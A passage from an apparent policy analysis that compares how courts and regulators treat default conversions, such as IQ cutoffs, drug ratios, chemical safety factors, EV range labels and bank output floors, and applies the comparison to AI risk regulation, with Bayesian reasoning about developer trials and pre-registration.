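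In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to decide how courts should combine multiple IQ scores. In May it dismissed the appeal without answering the question, saying only that it shouldn't have taken the case. The dismissal left the lower court's decision in place, so Alabama can't execute Smith. The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that the vote was 5–4.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, defended the dismissal. Alabama had suggested several ways to combine scores, including the average, the median and a composite, but the expert witnesses had used none of them and had interpreted all the scores together with other evidence. She noted that specialists disagree about the direction of the error. The dissenters thought higher scores were more likely to reflect a person's real intelligence, while a professional association argued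 that a group of scores near the cutoff could mean the true score was lower than any of them.

Her opinion doesn't bind other courts, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* describes the question as unresolved. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model has scores on several benchmarks. A fixed conversion needs a rule for combining them, and an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can often choose the result. Publishing the rule in advance is safest, even if experts disagree about which rule is best.

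### A grid for disability claims

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a table that helps officials decide who gets disability benefits. To qualify, a person must be unable to do any substantial work that exists in the national economy. Officials used to ask job experts about each claimant, but the government replaced much of this testimony with the table. For each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience, the table directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled".

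Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back problem and high blood pressure, lost her disability claim under the grid. An appeals court ruled that officials had to name specific jobs she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the government could decide once, for all claimants, whether enough jobs exist for people with a given set of abilities, because the answer doesn't depend on the individual claimant. Claimants could still present evidence about their own abilities, and officials weren't supposed to apply the grid to someone it didn't describe accurately.

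This division would suit AI risk well. A regulator could fix an estimate of how much a model with a given score helps a crime group that can use it. That is mostly a general question, and the experts in SaferAI's pilot answered it for a hypothetical group. The regulator could then hear evidence on whether criminals can get access to a particular company's model, and include the answer in the calculation as a separate probability of access.

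Some evidence is harder to classify. A company might show that its model solves hacking exercises well but fails whenever a network has unusual software. It would then be arguing that its model is atypical for its score, so the general answer is wrong for it. Under the approach in Campbell's case, the regulator would have to decide whether the grid describes this model accurately. A regulator that always found the grid accurate would be applying a fixed conversion, while one that readily found it inaccurate would be back to assessing each deployment.

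### The 100-to-1 drug ratio

US federal sentencing guidelines once treated one gram of crack cocaine as equivalent to 100 grams of powder cocaine, but judges could reject this conversion altogether. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the guidelines recommended 19 to 22.5 years in prison for a man convicted of drug and gun offences. For the same amount of cocaine in powder form, the range would have been about eight to nine years. The judge thought the ratio unfair and sentenced him to 15 years. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

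In *Spears v. United States* (2009), the court made clear that a judge who disagrees with the 100-to-1 ratio as a matter of policy can use a different one without pointing to any special fact about the defendant. The judge can use, for example, the 20-to-1 ratio that the trial judge had used for Spears. A general challenge to a conversion therefore succeeded in an individual case.

Kimbrough's challenge to the ratio succeeded because the sentencing guidelines were only advisory by then. The same ratio also determined the mandatory minimum sentences in the drug statute, where judges had to apply it. Kimbrough's 15 years was the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. California's breath ratio is likewise binding in one context and not in another.

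The Supreme Court also noted in *Kimbrough* that the commission responsible for the guidelines hadn't based the crack ratio on its usual study of past sentences, and had itself criticised the results. AI regulators could face similar challenges if they based a conversion on a few experts' guesses, especially if those experts had warned against using the exact numbers for decisions. Regulators would have a stronger defence if they had published their reasoning and trials supported the figures.

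If every judge can choose a ratio, two defendants with the same amount of crack could get different sentences because one judge used 20 to 1 and the other 100 to 1. Congress later reduced the statutory ratio to 18 to 1, which changed the rule for everyone. If an AI conversion is wrong in general, revising it for every company is fairer than making an exception for the first company to challenge it.

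### Students and widows

Two cases from the 1970s concern conclusive presumptions about individuals. In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), Connecticut charged out-of-state university students higher fees. If a student's legal address was outside Connecticut when she applied, the state treated her as a non-resident for as long as she was a student. Margaret Kline had applied from California but had since married a Connecticut resident, registered to vote in Connecticut and obtained a driving licence there. The Supreme Court held that the state had to let her prove that she lived in Connecticut.

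Two years later, in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975), the court upheld a similar-looking rule. A widow could claim certain Social Security benefits only if her marriage had lasted at least nine months before her husband died. Congress wanted to stop people from marrying a dying worker for the benefits. Concetta Salfi's husband died less than six months after their wedding, and the rule gave her no chance to prove that the marriage was genuine.

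The court distinguished the cases by each law's stated criterion. Connecticut said that fees depended on residence but refused to consider evidence of it. The social security law made benefits depend on how long the marriage had lasted, not on whether it was genuine. The court also thought that investigating people's motives for marrying would be difficult and expensive, and that Congress could reasonably prefer a simple rule even if it excluded some honest widows.

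### What the challengers disputed

These cases look more consistent when one separates a challenge to the score, a challenge to the conversion in general, and a claim that the conversion is wrong for one person.

| Case | What the challenger disputed | Did the court allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bransford* | The ratio for this driver | No |
| *McNeal* | The ratio for this driver or in general | Yes, to rebut the inference of impairment |
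| *Vangelder* | What breath machines measure in general | No, on the charge of being over the limit |
| *Hall* | The precision of the score, and whether it settles this person's condition | Yes, if the score is near the cutoff |
| *Campbell* | The use of a general finding about available jobs | No, but claimants can give evidence about their own abilities |
| *Kimbrough* and *Spears* | The drug ratio in general | Yes, under advisory guidelines |
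| *Vlandis* | Non-residence for this student | Yes |
| *Salfi* | The assumed motive for this marriage | No |

Courts most readily allowed challenges to the score. Even when California judges excluded evidence about the ratio, drivers could argue that the machine was faulty.

Drivers' general challenges to the conversion failed where lawmakers had chosen it and made it binding. One jury is badly placed to decide whether every breath machine in the state works on a false assumption, and the next jury might decide the opposite. Courts disagreed most about drivers who accepted that the conversion was reasonable on average but said it was wrong for them. The main disagreement about benchmark conversions is also whether evidence from a particular case can rebut a conversion that is reasonable on average.

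None of the challengers disputed only the legal consequence, though the drug cases come close. A judge might reject the 100-to-1 ratio because crack is less harmful than legislators believed, which is a claim about the facts. Another might think legislators understood the harm but set sentences that were too long. The second judge is more like the challenger who accepts a model's risk figure but still wants defenders to have the model.

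### Does the definition explain the results?

The simplest explanation is that a person can dispute the link between a proxy and a harm when the law defines the wrong by the harm, but not when it defines the wrong by the proxy. This explains why California's courts treat the same breath reading differently under the state's two drunk-driving offences, and it's close to the reason the Supreme Court gave for distinguishing Salfi's case from Kline's.

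Existing AI laws mostly fit this pattern too. California and New York define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and make no exception for harmless models. The EU's AI Act uses computing power only to presume a model's capabilities, so providers may contest the presumption, as ByteDance contested a different one under the Digital Markets Act.

Under the reasoning in *Bransford*, Hall's other evidence would have been irrelevant, because Florida's courts had in effect defined intellectual disability by an IQ score. The Supreme Court rejected that definition because the Constitution protects people who have the condition, regardless of the score a state uses to define it. Lawmakers can avoid arguments about individual cases by defining a wrong through a proxy only if no higher law requires them to consider the harm itself.

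An AI regulator could face the same limit. If a legislature told it to restrict models that pose a serious risk, and it restricted every model that scored above 60% on a benchmark, a company could argue that the regulator had failed to decide whether the company's model posed a serious risk. That argument would be much weaker if the legislature had written the 60% threshold into the law.

Lawmakers also can't use the definition to decide which kind of rule to write. California's legislators moved the breath ratio into the offence to avoid further hearings about it, and evidence about the ratio became irrelevant only because of that choice. Someone who thinks companies should be able to present evidence about their own deployments can accept the California Supreme Court's reasoning and still want a different law.

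What the person stood to lose doesn't explain most of these results, though high stakes may make courts more willing to limit what lawmakers can define. Hall could have lost his life, and the Supreme Court insisted on hearing his evidence. But Kline won a case about university fees, while Salfi lost one about income after her husband's death. McNeal and Bransford both faced criminal convictions for drink-driving, yet only the older offence left room for evidence about the ratio.

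How easily a court can check the evidence probably also matters. Kline had documents showing where she lived, but nobody could be sure why the couple in Salfi had married. Kline's documents are the same kind of evidence as Meehl's broken leg, while an AI company's claim that its customers are trustworthy is closer to the evidence in Salfi. This doesn't explain every case either, since the California Supreme Court allowed evidence about a driver's ratio without deciding whether anyone could measure it reliably.

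### Differences between trials and risk assessments

Most of these courts were deciding what one person had done or what condition that person had. McNeal either was or wasn't impaired when he drove through the red lights, and the jury had plenty of evidence apart from the breath test. An AI evaluator, by contrast, estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened. Suppose a company says its model has a 2% chance of contributing to a serious attack in the next year, and the fixed conversion gives 10%. A year without an attack would be likely under either estimate, so it would be only weak evidence about which was right.

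Past conduct also stays the same while a court considers it, but a company can relax its vetting or connect its model to new tools the day after a regulator accepts its evidence. The regulator would therefore have to make any exception conditional on the facts staying the same, as the AI Act does when it requires a provider to notify the Commission of substantial changes. Drivers can manipulate breath tests only slightly. The UNC School of Government reports Hlastala's estimate that rapid breathing before the test can lower a reading by as much as 11%.

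The Campbell and Salfi cases are closer to AI regulation, because they concern how officials should run programmes that handle many similar claims. But a wrong decision in those cases mainly hurts the claimant, whereas a regulator that wrongly accepts a company's evidence may harm people who had no part in the hearing. If the regulator gave the company the benefit of the doubt, as criminal courts do for defendants, those people would bear the risk.

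AI regulators also have no check as good as Vangelder's blood test. When a driver disputes a breath result, a laboratory can often check it against his blood. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is an uplift trial, but it measures what supervised participants who aren't criminals achieve, usually with a model that the developer has since replaced.

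## How regulators have treated default factors

Regulators of chemicals, cars and banks use standard numbers to turn a measurement into an estimate of harm or performance, and they publish in advance what evidence would justify using a different number. A company deciding whether to object therefore knows what it would have to prove.

### Tenfold factors for chemicals

Toxicologists often have to estimate a safe dose for people from experiments on animals such as rats. They take the highest dose that did the animals no harm and divide it by 100. This number is ten times ten, with one ten in case people are more sensitive than rats and the other for people who are more sensitive than average. The EPA's *Developing a Tiered Framework for Extrapolation Modeling* describes these tenfold factors as the standard approach. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

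Each ten covers two separate uncertainties. Toxicokinetics is about how much of a chemical reaches the vulnerable part of the body, and toxicodynamics is about how strongly that part reacts. The World Health Organization (WHO) splits the animal-to-human ten into 4.0 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics, and the human-to-human ten into two equal parts of about 3.16:

safe dose = no-effect dose in animals / (4.0 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16)

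The WHO's 2005 guidance on chemical-specific adjustment factors allows good data to replace any of these four numbers while the others stay at their defaults. Suppose the no-effect dose in rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The default divisor of 100 gives a safe dose of 0.1. Researchers then find that the same dose per kilogram leaves people with 1.5 times as much of the chemical in their blood as rats, rather than the four times assumed by default. The divisor falls to 1.5 × 2.5 × 10 = 37.5, and the safe dose rises to 0.27. If people had eight times as much in their blood, the divisor would be 200 and the safe dose 0.05.

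The EPA's *Guidance for Applying Quantitative Data to Develop Data-Derived Extrapolation Factors* (2014) takes the same approach. To replace a toxicokinetic component, assessors need to know whether the chemical or a breakdown product causes the harm, and whether the harm depends on the peak amount in the body or the total over time. The guidance includes case studies of real chemicals, so a company can see what kind of evidence succeeds.

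In its 2004 assessment of boron, for example, the EPA used data on how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove the chemical. It then lowered the divisor from the default of 100 to 66, which raised the safe dose by about half.

A company that challenges one component doesn't have to explain the whole extrapolation from rat to human. McNeal could similarly challenge the inference from breath to blood without disputing the inference from blood to impairment. But a company could measure all four components and report only those that came out below the default.

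Default factors aren't always cautious. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* compares how agencies allow for differences between people. The EPA's default is 10, but California's is 30 because it allows more for children and for genetic differences in how people process chemicals. The WHO's chemical safety programme has a probabilistic method that gives factors from 3.5 to 42, and even that relies mostly on data from healthy adults. Better evidence should therefore lower the safe dose for some chemicals.

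### Chloroform in drinking water

An agency may have to abandon a default because of its own scientific findings. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which leaves traces of chloroform, a chemical that causes tumours in rodents. When the EPA lacks data on low doses of a carcinogen, it assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose, so only a dose of zero carries no risk. In 1994 it therefore proposed a health goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. The goal isn't enforceable, but the EPA has to set the enforceable limit as close to it as feasible.

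An expert panel later concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a certain dose. Chloroform seems to kill cells, and the rapid growth of replacement cells can lead to tumours, so a dose too small to kill cells should carry no cancer risk. In March 1998 the EPA agreed and calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion based on cancer alone. It proposed 300 because smaller doses can harm the liver, but its final rule in December set the goal at zero.

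Chemical manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's zero goal for chloroform in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2000). The law required the EPA to use the best available peer-reviewed science, and the agency had called the science behind a threshold "well founded". The manufacturers accepted the no-threshold default as a general rule and argued only that it was wrong for chloroform, so their challenge was case-specific. The court didn't think a nonzero goal would change the EPA's policy, because the agency's guidelines already provided for dropping the default when there was enough evidence against it.

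The EPA said it wanted to hear from its Science Advisory Board first, but the board's report wouldn't be ready before the legal deadline. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had to act on the evidence it had, since later evidence might contradict any finding, and that calling the zero goal "interim" did not change this.

The EPA was also reconsidering its assumption that 80% of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. Changing this to 20% would lower the goal to 70 parts per billion. The court said that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70, the lowest figure in the plausible range, but couldn't justify zero, which was outside it. Suppose an AI regulator's default uplift is ten percentage points, and its own reviewers conclude that the figure for one model is between three and six. By the court's reasoning, the regulator could choose six as a precaution but couldn't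 keep ten.

The manufacturers won because the EPA had already accepted their main scientific point. The judgment would be much less help to a company whose evidence a regulator had reasonably rejected. The case may even give regulators a reason to withhold their view of the evidence until they have decided how to act on it. The EPA removed the zero goal after the ruling and adopted a goal of 70 in 2006.

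### Advice on abandoning defaults

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, addressed the EPA's defaults in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). The report supported the use of defaults but told the agency to explain the reasons for each one and be clearer about what would justify a departure. The council's committee couldn't agree on the criteria for departing, so its members published rival essays. Adam Finkel wanted any replacement for a default to be cautious too. Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted assessors to use the best science and leave caution to the officials who set the limits.

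In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the council recommended replacing a default only with an alternative that was "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. It also warned about unwritten defaults. Assessors who leave a chemical out of their calculations because they have no data on it are in effect assuming that it's harmless. An AI evaluator makes a similar assumption by estimating risk from a hacking benchmark that doesn't test social engineering and adding nothing to the estimate for social engineering.

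Between those two reports, the EPA changed the role of defaults in its cancer guidelines. *Carcinogen Risk Assessment*, the notice announcing the new guidelines, says they should make greater use of what scientists are learning about how cancers develop. Under the 2005 guidelines, assessors first analyse all the evidence about a chemical and use a default only if gaps remain. This is close to assessing each case separately, although chemicals with little data still get the default.

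### Range labels for electric cars

New electric cars in the United States have a label showing how far they can go on a full battery. Manufacturers measure this range on rollers in a laboratory, in separate tests for city and highway driving. The tests leave out heating, air conditioning and fast or aggressive driving, so most manufacturers multiply the results by 0.7. In an example from the EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*, a car that goes 200 miles in the highway test gets an adjusted highway range of 140 miles. If its adjusted city range is 168 miles, the label shows 155 miles, an average weighted 55% city and 45% highway.

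The Federal Register's *Revisions and Additions to Motor Vehicle Fuel Economy Label* (2011) explains that officials used to handle tests of advanced vehicles case by case, but set standard procedures because they expected many more to come to market. This fits Kaplow's argument that a rule is more likely to be worth writing if people will use it often.

The federal regulation *Calculation of fuel economy and CO2 emission values for labeling*, in the eCFR, lets a manufacturer replace the 0.7 with its own factor in two ways. The manufacturer can run three more laboratory tests, which cover aggressive driving, hot weather and cold weather. Or it can ask the EPA to approve a factor based on data from its customers' cars, preferably covering many drivers and representative routes and conditions. It can also put a lower driving range on the label if it thinks the calculated one is unrealistic.

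The eCFR's *Special procedures related to electric vehicles and hybrid electric vehicles* requires a manufacturer to get the EPA's approval before running laboratory tests to earn a factor. The manufacturer then submits its results and calculations, a written statement that nobody charged or warmed the car while it was cooling down for the cold test, and a list of the versions that will use the factor. The EPA replies in writing and explains any refusal. Requiring prior approval makes it harder to run the tests several times and submit only the best results. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, by contrast, a provider can choose its evidence after seeing the scores.

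The extra tests may not change the label range much. The EPA's *2026 Generic Electric Vehicle (EV) Label Calculator* includes a sample car with a laboratory range of 355 miles and a factor of 0.72004, which gives a label range of 255 miles, compared with 248 using the default factor.

But a manufacturer whose own factor would be 0.65 can keep 0.7, so the option of extra testing mostly makes label ranges longer. The same problem arises with the hypothetical AI companies whose uplift was eighteen points and who did not disclose it.

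### Labels compared with the road

Testers can check a car's range label by driving the car until it stops. In *Comparison of On-Road Highway Fuel Economy and All-Electric Range to Label Values*, Pannone and VanderWerp (2023) compared labels with results from *Car and Driver* magazine's highway tests at 75 miles per hour. On average, more than 350 combustion-engine cars beat their fuel economy labels by 4%, while electric cars fell 12.5% short of their range labels, as Mihalascu (2023) reports in *EVs Fail To Meet EPA Estimates More Often Than Gas Cars*. VanderWerp said that Teslas missed their labels by about twice as much as most electric cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Here's Why EV Range Estimates (Esp. Tesla's) Are Wrong* (2023).

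Tesla and Audi were the only two companies that ran the extra tests, according to an earlier InsideEVs article. Porsche used the default, partly because the extra tests take more preparation, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Model Y vs Porsche Taycan Real World Range Test*. In Edmunds' test, a Tesla Model Y with a label range of 291 miles went 263, while a Porsche Taycan 4S with a label range of 203 went 323. A buyer relying on the labels would have expected the Tesla to go 88 miles further, but the Porsche went 60 miles further.

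Even without the 0.7 adjustment factor, the Taycan's rated range would have been about 290 miles, still less than it achieved on the road. The test conditions or the way people drove must also have made a difference.

After comparing labels with road tests, Pannone and VanderWerp want the EPA to move the factor closer to 0.6 and make every manufacturer use the same procedure, which would be close to a fixed conversion. They have a good reason, since buyers use the labels to compare cars, and two ranges are hard to compare if one manufacturer has earned its own factor and the other hasn't.

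Whether 0.6 is more accurate depends on how people drive. *Consumer Oriented Energy Use and Range Metrics* finds that the labels of cars from 2020 to 2023 were reasonable for a steady 65 miles per hour, and that range falls by about 15% for each extra ten miles per hour. A car whose label is right at 65 should therefore fall about 15% short of it at 75, which is close to the 12.5% shortfall that Pannone and VanderWerp found. In Edmunds' tests, which include city driving, most cars apart from Teslas exceeded their labeled range. So even with plenty of road tests, someone has to decide which conditions the conversion should represent. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide whether its conversion should represent a typical attacker or a highly skilled one.

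The EPA has since tightened the test for earning a factor. In the cold test, manufacturers used to drive the car until its battery was empty and use the results from the whole drive. From model year 2025, they can use only two rounds of city driving with a ten-minute stop between them. A cold car uses extra energy to warm up, and a long drive spreads that energy over many miles, so the old test probably made short winter trips look too efficient. Manufacturers that had earned a factor under the old test must recalculate it and change their labels. An exception can therefore become outdated when the regulator learns more, even if the car hasn't changed.

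### Banks' own models and the output floor

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which can absorb losses if borrowers don't repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets international standards for how much capital banks need. Under its standardised approach, regulators give each kind of loan a fixed risk weight. A loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a weight of 100%, and a typical mortgage for 70% of a home's value has a weight of 30%. A bank's minimum capital is 8% of its loans after weighting, so it needs €80,000 for a €1 million loan to the company and €24,000 for a mortgage of the same size.

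Since the 2000s, banks have been able to use their own models instead if their regulator approves. A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and, for some loans, how much it would lose. It then puts these estimates into a conversion formula that the Basel Committee wrote and the bank can't change. The bank needs at least five years of data on defaults and has to compare its estimates regularly with what borrowers did. It must also use the same estimates in its own lending decisions, which makes it harder to give the regulator a different opinion of a borrower from the one it acts on.

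A bank with lower estimates of risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to be optimistic. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison in which 32 large banks had estimated the risk of the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although for most banks the effect was less than one point.

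Banks can honestly disagree about risk, and the committee also found that real differences between banks' assets explained most of the variation in their average risk weights. But *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), a study of German loans, found evidence that banks systematically underestimated risk when their capital requirements depended on their own models, and that banks with more to gain did so more.

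The Basel Committee added an output floor in 2017 to make banks' capital ratios more credible and easier to compare. Whatever a bank's models say, its weighted total can't be lower than 72.5% of the total under the standardised approach:

weighted total = the larger of (total from the bank's models) and (72.5% × standardised total)

Suppose a bank has a standardised total of €100 billion, which requires €8 billion of capital. Its models give €60 billion, which would require €4.8 billion. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion and the capital to €5.8 billion. Since the floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan, the bank can still use a very low estimate for its mortgages if its estimates for other loans are high enough.

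A bank whose loans really are safe can fairly object that, once it has reached the floor, better evidence can't reduce its capital requirement any further. The bank may also replace some safe loans with riskier ones that need no more capital. The committee accepted these drawbacks to limit the damage from models that underestimate risk.

Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. Australia has applied the full 72.5% since January 2023. The European Union started at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, while Britain plans to begin in January 2027. Canada had reached 67.5% when its regulator postponed further increases in 2025. American regulators proposed in 2023 that large banks stop using their own models for credit risk, but they hadn't completed the reform by the end of 2025. The largest American banks already had to meet the standardised requirement even if their models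 gave a lower one.

### What companies can replace

| | Chemicals | Electric cars | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence can replace | Any component of the factor of 100 | The 0.7 factor | Inputs to a fixed formula, such as the chance of default |
| What evidence is needed | Measurements in animals and people | Three more laboratory tests, or data from customers' cars | Years of data on borrowers |
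| Who checks it | The regulator's scientists, often with outside reviewers | The EPA, before and after the laboratory tests | The bank's regulator, before and during use |
| How far the result can move | Either way, with no general limit | Either way, but a manufacturer can avoid a lower factor by keeping 0.7 | The bank's weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of the standardised total |

Regulators in all three fields can check at least part of a company's evidence by repeating a test or waiting for an outcome. Another laboratory can measure a chemical in rats' blood, the EPA can test the car, and a bank's regulator can see which borrowers default. The EPA checks only about 15% of manufacturers' test results, but a manufacturer can't be sure that its own won't be among them.

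An AI regulator can also rerun a benchmark, but it can't test how the score translates into the number of successful attacks. It could still test some components of the risk, such as whether people with false documents can pass a company's vetting. Similarly, toxicologists can measure how much of a chemical reaches people's blood, but they can't deliberately give people harmful doses to check the final risk figure.

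A regulator can set a floor without knowing the right figure for each company, which makes a floor attractive where outcome data are scarce. With a default uplift of ten percentage points and a floor of 72.5% of the default, no company could get its figure below 7.25 points. A company whose true uplift was two points would lose most of the benefit of proving it. The floor also gives little protection if the default is much too low, because it only limits how far a company can move below the default. Murray and colleagues' two panels could disagree by far more than the quarter or so that a bank can gain from its models.

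Banking regulators have also had to deal with borrowers that rarely default, such as large companies and other banks. Lenders have few past losses on these borrowers from which to estimate future ones. In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose when such borrowers default, and gave them fixed values instead. Banks can still use their own estimates for mortgages, where they have data on many more defaults. Serious attacks using a particular AI model are more like defaults by large companies, because a regulator may see few or none before the developer replaces the model.

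## How strong the rebutting evidence must be

The EU's AI Act requires a provider's arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" but doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. A regulator can be more exact if it treats its default as an uncertain estimate, combines that estimate with the developer's evidence, and decides in advance how much remaining risk it will accept.

### Combining a default with a trial

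It helps to express uplift as a ratio. If 5% of beginners succeed at a task without a model and 15% succeed with one, the uplift is threefold. On a logarithmic scale, doubling people's success rate and halving it are equally far from no effect, so a regulator can reasonably describe its uncertainty about the ratio with a normal distribution (a bell curve) on that scale. The combined estimate is then an average in which the more precise source counts for more:

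m = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

s = 1 / √(1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Here m₀ is the natural logarithm of the default uplift, and s₀ is its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain it is. The trial's figures are m₁ and s₁, and the combined figures are m and s. The formula weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so dividing ln(upper/lower) by 3.92 gives the standard deviation for a published 95% range.

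In the following illustration, the default is invented. The trial figure is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task.

| | Uplift | 95% range | Logarithm of uplift | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 1 to 9 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 25% |
| Trial | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 75% |
| Combined | 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.28 | |

The trial gets three times the weight of the default because its range is much narrower. Even so, there is about a 29% chance that the uplift is more than twofold.

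The three positions on benchmark conversions correspond to different values of s₀. If a regulator sets s₀ to zero, the conversion is fixed, because the default gets all the weight and no trial can change the figure. If s₀ is very large, the default gets almost no weight and the regulator relies on the evidence about the case. A regulator can therefore make a default nearly fixed, without admitting it, by overstating the default's precision. If the regulator gave the threefold default a range of 2 to 4.5, the same trial would lower the estimate only to 2.4. Experts' estimates of cyber risk have been far too uncertain to justify a range that narrow.

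The formula assumes that the default and the trial measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. Students in a supervised laboratory differ from terrorists, so an evaluator might widen the trial's range to account for this. The calculation is also approximate because the 1.42 comes from a statistical model with its own starting assumptions.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the regulator requires a safeguard, such as blocking most detailed laboratory questions, for any model whose uplift is more than twofold. The combined estimate of 1.7 is below that limit, so the developer asks to drop the safeguard. Whether the regulator should agree depends on how bad each mistake would be.

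Let p be the chance that the uplift is more than twofold, and suppose that missing a real danger costs 20 times as much as keeping an unneeded safeguard. The regulator should drop the safeguard only if the expected cost of doing so is lower than the expected cost of keeping it:

20 × p < 1 × (1 − p), so p < 1/21, or about 4.8%

With a 29% chance of more than twofold uplift, the rebuttal fails by a wide margin, since the expected loss from dropping the safeguard is about eight times that from keeping it. The default is only partly responsible, because the trial alone would still leave a 14% chance of uplift that large.

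A second trial as precise as the first could justify dropping the safeguard by itself only if it found that models slightly reduced people's success. A trial that found the same 1.42 could also justify it if it had about three and a half times as much information, which would narrow the range to roughly 1.0 to 2.0. That suggests about 530 participants instead of 153. But adding participants might not be enough, because Hong and colleagues' range also allows for differences between tasks, and they had only five.

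A developer could fairly complain that few companies will meet this standard. But the ratio of 20 isn't right for every safeguard. Monitoring conversations for signs of misuse may do little harm, while banning a model's release could deprive many people of something useful. If missing a danger were only twice as bad as an unneeded ban, the limit would be one in three, and the same trial would be enough. So a developer might have enough evidence to avoid a ban but not enough to stop monitoring.

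These ratios are value judgements. The regulator should publish them before it sees any developer's evidence, because otherwise it could choose whichever ratio gives the answer it wants. The calculation treats every uplift above twofold as equally bad. A more detailed calculation would give extra weight to the chance of a ninefold uplift, which would make rebuttal even harder.

### The lowest of five trials

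So far, the calculation has assumed that the developer ran one trial. Suppose instead that it ran five equally precise trials of the same model and submitted only the lowest result. (Nothing suggests that Active Site did this. Its trial is useful here only for the numbers.)

The standard error, the amount by which a trial's result typically varies by chance, is 0.32 on the logarithmic scale here. The lowest of five such results is on average about 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so a simple correction is to add 1.16 × 0.32, or about 0.37, to the trial's 0.35. This raises the estimated uplift from 1.42 to about 2.1.

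| What the developer submits | Combined uplift | Chance of more than twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 77% |
| The only trial it ran, which found 1.42 | 1.7 | 29% |
| The lowest of five trials, corrected from 1.42 to 2.1 | 2.3 | 67% |
| All five trials, with an average of 1.42 | 1.5 | 2% |

A regulator that didn't know about the other four trials would put the chance at 29% instead of about 67%. But a developer that averaged 1.42 across all five trials would have a strong case, and could drop the safeguard even with a cost ratio of 20. Developers with good results therefore benefit from a rule that everyone disclose all their trials.

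The correction requires knowing how many trials there were. The lower of two trials is expected to fall 0.56 standard errors below the mean, and the lowest of ten 1.54. If the regulator can't find out how many there were, it could limit the resulting error with a floor like the one for banks' own models.

### Who has to prove what

The developer should have to prove that its figure is lower than the default, since it holds most of the evidence. California's frontier AI law divides the work in a similar way, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims.

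Laws against misleading statements can help the regulator get evidence that a developer would rather withhold. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. A developer that described one reassuring trial and concealed four worrying ones might break this rule, although the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

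The regulator should require a safeguard on weaker evidence than it would need to remove one. This doesn't call for a lower standard of evidence for raising a figure, because the regulator already treats wrongly omitting a safeguard as worse than wrongly requiring one. Suppose another model has a default uplift of 1.2, with a range of 0.67 to 2.2. The chance of more than twofold uplift is 4.4%, just low enough to do without the safeguard. A small trial then finds threefold uplift, with a range of 0.5 to 18. The combined estimate rises only to 1.3, but the chance of more than twofold uplift rises to about 7%. The regulator should therefore require the safeguard, although in the earlier example a much more precise trial was not enough to justify removing one.

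If the regulator also gave extra weight to evidence of danger when calculating the estimate, it would count the same caution twice, and nobody could tell how cautious the final decision was. McClellan and North's proposal for the EPA would avoid this by keeping caution out of the estimate. A competitor could also run five trials of a rival's model and send the regulator only the highest result. That result would need the same correction in the opposite direction.

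In an emergency, such as a report that criminals can get past a model's safeguards, the regulator could raise the model's risk figure on weaker evidence for a few weeks while it checks. A mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The regulator should have to meet the ordinary standard to keep the higher figure after that.

### Registering trials in advance

If developers must register each trial before it starts, the regulator can count the trials. Registration also stops a developer from choosing among the results of a single trial after seeing them.

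Active Site's trial shows how much choice a developer can have over which figure to cite. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. By that measure, people with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without, with a range of 0.24 to 2.62. In a later analysis, they estimated the ratio at 1.32 for the same three tasks and 1.42 for a typical task. A developer that wanted the lowest figure would cite 0.79. Because Hong and colleagues registered their plan, anyone can check which outcome they chose in advance.

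In this case the choice of outcome barely matters, because the 0.79 is too imprecise to get much weight. Combining it with the default gives an uplift of 1.6 and a 31% chance of more than twofold uplift. The choice matters more when a low result also looks precise. The regulator needn't reject every analysis that researchers think of later, since Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis used more of their data. But the regulator could widen the range of an unregistered result, and it shouldn't combine several results from the same participants as if they were separate trials.

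The registration should name the exact version of the model, the main outcome and the planned number of participants. The developer should have to report every registered trial, including any it abandons. A developer could still run a secret pilot and register the trial only if the pilot looked promising, so someone has to be able to look inside the company for unregistered trials.

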